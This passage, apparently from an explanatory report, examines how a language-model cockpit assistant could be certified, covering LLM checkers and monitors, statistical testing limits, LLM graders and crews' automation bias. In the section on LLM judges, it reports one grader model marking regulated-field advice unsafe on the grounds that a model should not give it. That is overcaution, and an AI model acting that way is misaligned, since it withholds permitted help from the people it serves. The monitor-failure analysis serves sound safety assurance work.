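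A checker from another company should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of model built to make judgements.

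*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more encouraging. When three leading models checked the same work, their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, so a second checker can catch some of what the first one misses. But low overlap does not show that the errors are independent. If two checkers each erred independently on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong.

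Improving version B may also make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models tend to contradict themselves, which checkers notice, while stronger ones make mistakes inside well-organised and consistent arguments. Suppose a better version B cuts its error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, but the checker's miss rate rises from 20% to 50%. Wrong advice reaching the crew then falls from 1 output in 500 to 1 in 1,000, so a fivefold improvement in the model only halves it.

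The company therefore needs to measure the miss rate on version B's real mistakes, because errors that engineers insert for a test may be much easier to spot.

### False alarms and second attempts

A checker also blocks some good advice. *SLMJury* (2026) examined the errors of the three best small models it tested as judges. About 60% to 65% were wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the rest were right answers that it rejected. Because most of version B's advice is right, even a modest false alarm rate can account for most of the blocked messages. Suppose the checker catches half of the mistakes and wrongly blocks 5% of the good advice:

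| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written by version B | 9,900 | 100 |
| Blocked | 495 | 50 |
| Shown to the crew | 9,405 | 50 |

About 91% of the blocked messages were right. A stricter checker would catch more mistakes but would usually block more good advice too. Jin and colleagues found this trade-off when they turned each disputed answer into a specific question about the image. The extra check rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. That was worthwhile in their study, where wrong answers were common. If only 1 accepted answer in 100 were wrong, the same rates would remove about 24 wrong answers and 1,198 right ones from every 10,000 accepted answers.

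The company could have version B try again after each rejection, as the medical interface does. The crew would get more advice, but wrong advice would have more chances to pass the checker. Suppose an unusual failure makes version B wrong half the time, and the checker misses half of those mistakes and accepts 95% of the right advice. After one attempt, the crew sees wrong advice 25% of the time, right advice 47.5% of the time and nothing 27.5% of the time. If version B keeps trying until something passes, and the attempts are independent, the crew sees wrong advice 25 / (25 + 47.5) = 34% of the time.

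In practice the attempts may not be independent, and feedback from a poor checker can reinforce an error. Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up right, while 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval.

### What the crew has left after a block

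An autopilot's fallback can keep the aircraft level until someone decides what to do next, but an assistant that falls back to "Advice unavailable" leaves the crew to solve the problem without it. This is most likely to happen in unusual emergencies, because the training data cover them least well and the assistant's output is most likely to fail a conservative monitor's checks.

An average can hide how often the monitor blocks advice during the most difficult failures. Suppose 95% of failures are simple, and the monitor blocks the advice in 1% of them. The other 5% involve several faults at once, and it blocks the advice in 40% of those. The assistant is then available in 97% of failures overall but in only 60% of the most difficult ones. The applicant should report these figures separately and test both cases in a simulator, including the moment when the advice becomes unavailable.

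The display also has to hold the whole message until the monitor has checked it. If version B displays words as it writes them, the crew may read "Divert to the longer runway" before the monitor has checked the rest of the sentence. But holding the message delays it, and a crew that waits ten seconds for advice and then learns there is none is worse off than one that started the checklist immediately.

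A better fallback is simpler help that doesn't depend on the model. When the hydraulic pressure falls, conventional software can open the approved checklist at once and leave it on the screen. If Version B's advice passes the checks, it appears beside the checklist. If the monitor blocks the advice, the crew continues through the checklist from the step it had reached.

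## How much can testing and statistics show?

Even with a checker and a fallback, some wrong advice will reach the crew, and the authority will want to know how often. The company can estimate this without listing version B's outputs. It randomly samples situations that crews will meet, runs the complete system on each, and counts the unsafe outputs. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and aviation safety targets take the same form.

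### What a clean test proves

Suppose the system gives unsafe advice with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean test, the company looks for the value at which such a test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that at most one output in 100,000 is unsafe, it needs about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 470,000 trials.

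The same formula applies to hours of operation. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, the company needs about 3 billion hours without that failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years.

An assistant that advises only after a system failure is much easier to test. If relevant failures occur once per 1,000 flight hours, as in the earlier examples, each simulated failure represents 1,000 hours of flying. The last column assumes that a pilot needs five minutes to judge each output.

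| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Highest error rate per system failure | Clean trials needed | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

A system needs an error rate far below the limit to pass such a test reliably. If version B were wrong in 1 failure out of 200, half the rate allowed for a major condition, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. For a 95% chance, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 5,800.

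### The classic argument about ultra-reliable software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the best-known case against relying on tests for the most demanding reliability targets. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

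Testing can still take impractically long when developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a real program, whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% per input over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last one to appear would take 340,000 years.

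Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the versions may fail on the same inputs. If each failed independently on one input in a million, two would almost never fail together. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can reveal such shared failures but cannot rule them out. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not show it.

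Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After t hours without a failure, that observer should give even odds that the next t hours will also pass without one. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record. But even if a developer's last ten products all met their targets, by the same reasoning the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, far below the confidence required for a catastrophic failure condition.

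Nobody tests conventional software to 10⁻⁹ either, as a defender of version B could point out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some people used their argument to defend certifying software without measuring its failure rate. Both authors disagreed, because the industry had collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. But version B's case would depend much more heavily on testing than the altimeter's, because version B lacks the altimeter's links between requirements and code.

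### A 2026 proposal for certification by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate for neural networks that works even if the tester cannot see inside the network. The authority first sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation the system must withstand. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the failure rate is below δ.

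This division of work makes sense because engineers cannot calculate how much risk the public should accept. It also lets anyone repeat the test against the same two values.

For a car's pedestrian detector, the test would work like this:

1. Choose an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies within ε, for example with glare or a scratched lens, and run the network on each.
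3. For each copy, record the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and rescale them if they do not.
5. Calculate from that distribution how often a wrong answer would score above a set threshold.
6. Repeat this for other images, average the results and add a margin of error.

Step 5 can produce a far lower estimate of the failure rate than counting failures can. Suppose the wrong answers in 1,000 copies have an average score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and in a normal distribution only about one value in a billion lies beyond that point. Counting 1,000 trials without a failure supports an upper limit of only 3 in 1,000. The lower estimate depends on assuming that the distribution keeps its shape far beyond any score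 the testers observed. If a narrow flaw made the network fail on one copy in 100,000, the testers would have a 99% chance of missing it, and the scores they saw could still look normal. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method could certify an unsafe system in this way.

The margin in step 6 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the results being averaged:

n = ln(1 / (1 − confidence)) / (2 × margin²)

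For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which makes the test impossible. Levy and Perl describe the inequality as conservative. Counting failures directly would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure at the same confidence.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) reports the experiments behind the method. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of exact counts. On five ACAS Xu networks, the exact method timed out after 24 hours, so there were no exact counts to compare RoMA's estimates with. The six artificial networks failed on 11% to 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point matters little at those rates, but it is 10 million times a target of 10⁻⁹.

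The experiments tested two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers swapped words for similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. The scores were not normally distributed when the researchers introduced typing errors, even after rescaling. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of an exhaustive count, but the guarantee no longer applied.

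Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide the target among causes such as glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. If glare were present 1% of the time and caused a failure with probability 10⁻⁸, for example, it would account for 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the target. They report no measured failure rate for the system, so the example does not show that a real network could meet the target.

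The method also measures stability rather than correctness. It starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the network misses in a clear image does not count against the network. The company could adapt the method to version A, which scores 40 fixed messages. Version B has no fixed set of wrong answers to score, and Levy and Perl leave large language models to future work.

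### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to decide how many candidate answers a system should show. Suppose the assistant gives each nearby airport a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a less suitable airport. The company has nine past failures for which experts agreed on the best airport. In those cases, the best airport received these scores:

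0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14, 0.21, 0.25, 0.32, 0.47, 0.80

The company wants the display to include the best airport at least 80% of the time. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets the cutoff at the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of past cases and α is the allowed miss rate. With nine past cases and a miss rate of 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 0.47. After a new failure, the assistant shows every airport that scores 0.47 or less.

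This works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its best airport is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being in the first eight. This holds even if the assistant's scores are poor, but the threshold then rises and the crew sees a longer list of airports.

Conformal prediction needs about as much data as counting. With only nine scores, a miss rate of 1% requires the tenth score, which does not exist, so the assistant would have to show every airport. The company needs at least 99 past cases for that rate, and at least 999,999 for a rate of one in a million.

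The guarantee also holds only on average, so, like the monitor's overall availability, it can hide poor results in complicated failures. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without strong assumptions.

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) compares two ways researchers have applied the idea to generated text. One is to remove doubtful claims from an answer until what remains is likely to be true. This can make the answer vague, and it does nothing about omissions, the most common mistakes in the cockpit tests described earlier. If the software removed "Expect longer landing distance" as doubtful, the remaining text could be accurate and still dangerous.

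Other methods generate several answers and show a set that probably includes an acceptable one. That guarantee fails if none of the generated answers is acceptable. Even when it holds, a crew in an emergency has to work out which answer to follow.

Li and colleagues mention a related method as a way to produce certifiable outputs, but say that aviation systems with built-in measures of uncertainty are still rare.

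### Do the trials resemble real use?

The 3/n limit applies only to the mix of situations that the testers drew from. Suppose version B is wrong in 0.1% of simple failures and 5% of complicated ones. If 1% of the test cases are complicated, version B's error rate in testing is about 0.15%. If 5% of failures in service are complicated, its error rate in service is about 0.35%, more than twice as high, although the system has not changed.

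Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability estimate from one environment to another. The company can reduce the problem by declaring the assistant's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) and by testing complicated failures separately. But it has few real emergencies to draw on, so engineers have to invent most of the test cases, and they will not think of every combination that crews eventually meet.

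### Are the trials independent?

A company can easily produce 30,000 test cases by writing 300 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. But if the assistant handles all versions of a scenario the same way, the company has only 300 independent trials, and the limit is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

The emergency tests by Yuan and colleagues suggest that test results may not be independent in practice, since the best model's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a nuclear power plant's protection system as an example to show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an undesirably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. They recommend including doubts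 about independence in the calculation, which produces a weaker but more defensible claim.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

If each piece of advice takes ten seconds to generate, 100 computers can produce 3 million in about three and a half days, but pilots would need 250,000 hours to judge them at five minutes each. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap simulation had made long tests feasible, and that confidence now depended more on whether testers could trust the mechanism that decides which results are correct.

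Language models can do the grading, and they do it fairly well when they have a correct answer to compare with. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a model that graded legal answers against official ones. The model agreed with people 88.3% of the time, passed about 3% of the incorrect answers and failed 15% of the correct ones. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model checked reported security flaws against known evidence and agreed with two experts on 48 of 50.

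Version B's advice usually has no official answer, and models are less reliable without one. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade answers to about 350 prompts, along with translations and paraphrases of those answers. The models were more consistent on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and such advice is closer to a cockpit assistant's job. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. GPT-4o-Mini, which had written the answers, gave all the regulated advice the same safety label in all six languages.

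A grader that gives every output the same label looks perfectly consistent but provides no information. For the same reason, a high rate of agreement between graders is weak evidence of accuracy when failures are rare. Two graders who each mark a random 1% of outputs as unsafe will agree on about 98% of all outputs.

Other studies differ widely on how reliable models are as graders. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that three models gave the same label to only 22.4% of about 276,000 responses, and that the choice of grader could determine whether a safety measure appeared to help or harm. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but it compared them on only 80 examples. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an audit of 855 cases found that a model grading assistants with memory missed 2 unsafe answers but wrongly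 flagged 112 safe ones. Several of these graders are older models, and newer ones may do better.

False alarms matter because they can hide the rate that the company wants to measure. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, explain how to correct for them. If a grader flags a share D of unsafe outputs and a share F of safe ones, a true failure rate of α produces flags at a rate of:

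F + (D − F) × α

Suppose the grader catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A perfect system would have 5% of its outputs flagged, and a system that fails once in 10,000 would have 5.0085% flagged. To tell them apart, the company needs an extremely precise estimate of the false alarm rate, which would take about 18 million safe outputs labelled by people, compared with about 30,000 if people judged the outputs themselves. The method is more useful for higher failure rates, such as the 25% in one of Feng and colleagues' illustrations.

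Having people review everything the grader flags would be better. False alarms would then add review time but not distort the result, and if the reviewers found no real failures, the limit would become 3/(n × D). The company would need about 33,300 trials to support a rate of 1 in 10,000, but pilots would read only the 1,700 or so flagged outputs, which would take about 140 hours instead of 2,500. The weak point is D, because the company can measure it only on mistakes it already knows about, and the grader may be worst at detecting rare ones.

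*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that skips difficult cases and keeps its error rate below a chosen limit on the rest. That limit does not ensure that the grader catches rare unsafe outputs. If only 1 output in 10,000 is unsafe, a grader that passes every output has an error rate of 1 in 10,000 but misses every unsafe output.

### What an update does to earlier trials

Suppose version B completes 30,000 trials without an error, and the company then retrains it to improve its advice on electrical faults. The trials are evidence about the old model, and the new one may do worse after a hydraulic failure. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to conventional software in 1993: a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and developers can gain confidence in the repaired program only by running it for a long time.

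The company can run the new model on the old test cases, but this works much better for version A. If the new model chooses a different message in 150 of 30,000 cases, software can find those cases and pilots need to review only those. Version B might word nearly all of its 30,000 answers differently, so someone would have to decide which differences matter.

Test cases also lose their value once developers have used them to improve the system. If version B fails one of 30,000 trials, and passes them all after the company fixes the mistake, the 3/n limit does not apply, because the company adjusted the system to pass that particular test. To use the limit, the company needs new cases drawn at random.

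Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. They argue that this is practical because their test is automatic. That is true when a failure is just a changed label, but if a language model does the grading, the company also has to recheck the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders validated on one model's outputs can become less accurate on another's. Monitoring in service can add evidence later, but it cannot support the approval of an update that nobody has used yet.

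### Which failure rates can testing support?

Testing alone could plausibly support a major failure condition (assurance level C) for an assistant that advises only after a failure. The company needs at least 300 varied scenarios, and pilots can judge the results in a week. Current models do not appear good enough to pass. Yuan and colleagues measured a 2.7% rate of safety violations for GPT-5.6-sol. At that rate, the chance of 300 trials without a violation is about 0.03%, though a finished product should do better.

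Testing is much harder for a hazardous condition. The company could run and grade 30,000 trials, but it would struggle to write 30,000 independent scenarios that resemble real emergencies. For a catastrophic condition, it would need 3 million, and a small error in any of the assumptions would change the result by more than the rate it was trying to measure.

The limits are stricter for a display that is always in use. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 simulators could complete in about four months. A rate of 10⁻⁷ would take them 34 years, unless they ran faster than real time. Butler and Finelli considered rates below 10⁻⁷ infeasible to demonstrate for real-time software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that no single numerical limit applies to every system, because the limit depends on the evidence that developers can collect.

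Testing is more useful when combined with a confined or monitored design. It can quickly measure how often common events happen, such as the monitor blocking advice. If the monitor blocks 40% of advice after complicated failures, 100 trials will usually give an estimate within 10 percentage points of that.

Checking helps less when a second language model does it. If version B and the checker each completed 300 trials without a failure, the results would support a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each. The company cannot multiply these rates to claim 1 in 10,000 for the pair, because both may fail on the same cases. It has to test them together, which again takes 30,000 trials.

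A monitor made of conventional software can reduce the testing an assistant needs by blocking its most dangerous mistakes. Suppose version B puts its recommended runway in a fixed slot, and the monitor calculates the landing distance and blocks any runway that is too short. The company can verify the monitor under DO-178C. If it can also show that no remaining mistake would be worse than major, it needs 300 clean trials of the assistant rather than 30,000.

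## Can a human reader be relied on to catch a wrong output?

The company could ask the authority to count the crew as a further check, because version B only advises and the pilots decide. Pilots have trained for hydraulic failures, can look out of the window, and may share fewer of a language model's mistakes than a second model would. The FAA already treats an error that the crew can easily detect as less dangerous than one they would believe. If pilots reliably recognised version B's bad advice, that advice might do little more harm than a blank screen.

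People often defend decision aids by saying that a human will catch wrong outputs. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard for software whose designers can't anticipate every situation.

If version B is wrong in 1 system failure out of 100, as in the earlier examples, wrong advice appears 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, which is the limit for a major failure condition. The crew would have to catch 99 out of 100 pieces of wrong advice to bring the rate down to the limit for a hazardous one.

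Readers can catch a wrong output only if they can tell that the advice is wrong, have time to check it, have information from a source other than the assistant, and can still judge the situation for themselves after reading the recommendation. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports that reviews of clinical software link overreliance mainly to complex tasks, heavy mental load and the effort of checking. A crew dealing with a system failure may face all three.

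### Pilots and a flawed route

The 1997 paper draws on experiments with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives the pilots' results in detail. The pilots rerouted four flights around bad weather, with ten pilots using each of three versions of a planning tool. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's route was poor because the software treated the forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together.

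| Version of the tool | What the computer did | Pilots who chose the poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Worked out fuel and arrival times for routes that the pilot drew | 1 of 10 |
| On request | Also found a route within the pilot's limits for turbulence and rain | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | Also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem | 4 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the counts were four pilots and one. If the design made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

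Another flight gives stronger evidence that suggestions changed what pilots did. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, compared with 2 of the 10 who sketched their own. Most of the other eight who sketched stayed farther from the storm. All of these routes were reasonable, and everyone had access to the same weather data, but the pilots reached their decisions differently. Those who sketched had to choose each leg in turn, which made them zoom in on the point where the route passed close to the storm and consider that the forecast might be wrong. Those who could get suggestions mostly looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

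Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for why pilots accept a computer's poor suggestions. On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions also worked out a different kind of route, more than in either of the other groups. Several then rejected a better western route because part of it had moderate turbulence, and took the computer's route instead without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. Evidence that crews look at alternatives is therefore not enough for an applicant to show that they check the advice.

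The suggestions also helped, so removing them would have drawbacks. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north.

### Clinicians and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but many recent experiments are medical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

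| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers had the mammogram as an independent source and the training to interpret it. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The review warns against applying the percentages directly to practice because the product was simulated.

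In a 2025 study of remote patient monitoring, nursing students and nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Performance fell sharply even when the screen also showed data that didn't support the prediction. The share of correct answers cannot fall by more than 100%, so the researchers must have used another measure, and the figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

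*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, but wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than having no advice.

Results from trials of language models are more mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. So besides accepting bad advice, people can fail to benefit from good advice.

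Most such trials use written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested conditions closer to those in a cockpit, because the system made spoken suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. It reports a sign of overreliance, which fits the 1997 finding that an early recommendation influences how people assess the situation itself.

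The best counter-evidence comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists who worked with the chatbot from those of colleagues who worked without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from their colleagues'. This is reassuring about routine use, but the comparison pools all consultations, so it is weak evidence of what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong.

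### How much credit can the crew get?

In the San Antonio case, 40% of the pilots who got automatic suggestions accepted the poor route. Very experienced radiologists were wrong on 54.5% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, although they would have misjudged some of those without it. If a crew missed version B's mistakes at similar rates, they would catch roughly half of them, but the company needed them to catch 99%. They would act on wrong advice 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, which is 40 to 55 times the limit for a hazardous failure condition.

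These are rough figures from different tasks. With only ten pilots, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, but even 12% is far above 1%.

Crews in service might also do worse than people in experiments, who see mistakes often. Version B would give wrong advice once in 100,000 flight hours, about nine times the average flying experience of Layton's pilots, so most crews would never have seen it fail. They might also lose practice at solving such problems on their own. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, warns that controllers lose the skills they need for novel events when their tools leave them to intervene only rarely.

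The company could measure the miss rate by giving crews wrong advice in a simulator. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 300 trials, with every mistake caught, to show that crews miss no more than 1 in 100. A crew that has caught one planted mistake will look for the next, so the company might need nearly 300 different crews.

### Why a convincing explanation may not help

One possible remedy is to have version B explain its advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) treats operational explainability as a new problem for cockpit design. Even if a data scientist can explain how a trained model works, no amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow its calculations in flight. The pilot needs reasons that help with the decision at hand, in familiar terms and in time to act on them.

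A crew could use a reason such as "The hydraulic failure raises the landing distance to 6,400 feet, and the runway ahead is 5,900 feet long." A chart of which inputs most influenced the model might help its developers but would be of little use to a crew.

The paper's requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness, and developers can scale them to the maturity of the design and the autonomy of the AI. The paper notes that pilots will reject advice from an assistant they don't trust. But trust improves safety only if pilots trust the advice more when it is right than when it is wrong.

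Suppose version B is right 90% of the time, and pilots find its explanation convincing for 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice. A convincing explanation should then raise their confidence from 90% to only 90.5%:

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.905

If the pilots feel almost certain after reading the explanation, it has made them more confident without making them more accurate. If the explanation instead gives the two distances, the pilots can compare them with the aircraft's performance tables. If 95% of right advice and only 20% of wrong advice passes this check, the pilots' confidence in advice that passes should rise from 90% to 97.7%.

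Fluency is a poor guide to whether advice is correct, because a language model can write equally well in support of right and wrong advice. People are used to speakers who hesitate when they are unsure. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that language models can present errors confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

The experimental evidence is less complete. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes this bias worse than other kinds of output do. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier research mostly checked whether the diagnoses were correct and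 neglected how the explanations influenced physicians.

### Designing for a reader who can disagree

*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is FAA guidance on building AI into the agency's own ground systems. It concentrates on the design of decision support tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans in air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. Its intended readers are the specialists, engineers and managers who develop or buy these tools. A company certifying a cockpit assistant could draw on the guidance, but it is not a means of compliance for aircraft equipment.

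Philip Smith also led the flight-planning research. Its recommendations included displaying information sparingly, making it obvious whether a map shows current or forecast weather, and considering alerts for critical information that the user has overlooked. For version B, an alert might read "You have not checked the landing distance," which points out the omission without proposing an answer.

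In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) attribute inappropriate reliance partly to designing AI around complete recommendations and ignoring the rest of the decision. An assistant could instead help the crew earlier, for example by marking the airports whose runways are too short, and let them choose among the rest. Crews might then choose less efficient routes, since pilots in the flight-planning results who planned for themselves missed the most efficient route more often. That seems acceptable where wrong advice is more dangerous than a longer flight.

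### The FDA's test of independent review

US medical regulation uses the reader's ability to check advice as a legal dividing line. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a device. The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January, explains which software qualifies. It must meet all four criteria:

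1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

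The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. The output should also show anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record.

The FDA illustrates the test with two programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a particular patient. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and is not a device, because it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from the drug labels. The other ranks treatments for depression without providing those things, so it is a device, even though its rankings might be just as accurate.

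Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion however good its explanation is, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them. The risk of inaction matters for version B, because omissions were the most common mistakes in the cockpit tests. The January revision moved this concern about time from the third criterion to the fourth. National Law Review noticed a leftover reference in the third, and the 29 January version corrects the text.

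If aviation used the FDA's test, version B's emergency advice would fail it, and the company could no longer argue that the crew's review makes an authority's review unnecessary. Failing would not bar the assistant from the aircraft, because software that fails the test is only subject to FDA regulation as a device.

The test is also more lenient than the experiments suggest it should be. It asks what the software enables a professional to do, and although the FDA says some developers may need usability tests, it does not require every developer to measure how often users catch mistakes. The radiologists could review every mammogram independently and still followed wrong suggestions. (Software that reads mammograms is a device in any case, because it analyses images.)

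### What a changing screen costs the reader

Checking is harder when the screen keeps changing. Pilots learn to scan their instruments in a practised order, and their training assumes that the same information will be in the same place each time. *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface* (Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues, 2019) lists consistency, layout and grouping among 40 issues for evaluators to consider. According to the paper, manufacturers very rarely change a whole interface, so evaluators usually assess one new or modified element at a time. An assistant that composes its own screens could change many elements at once during a flight.

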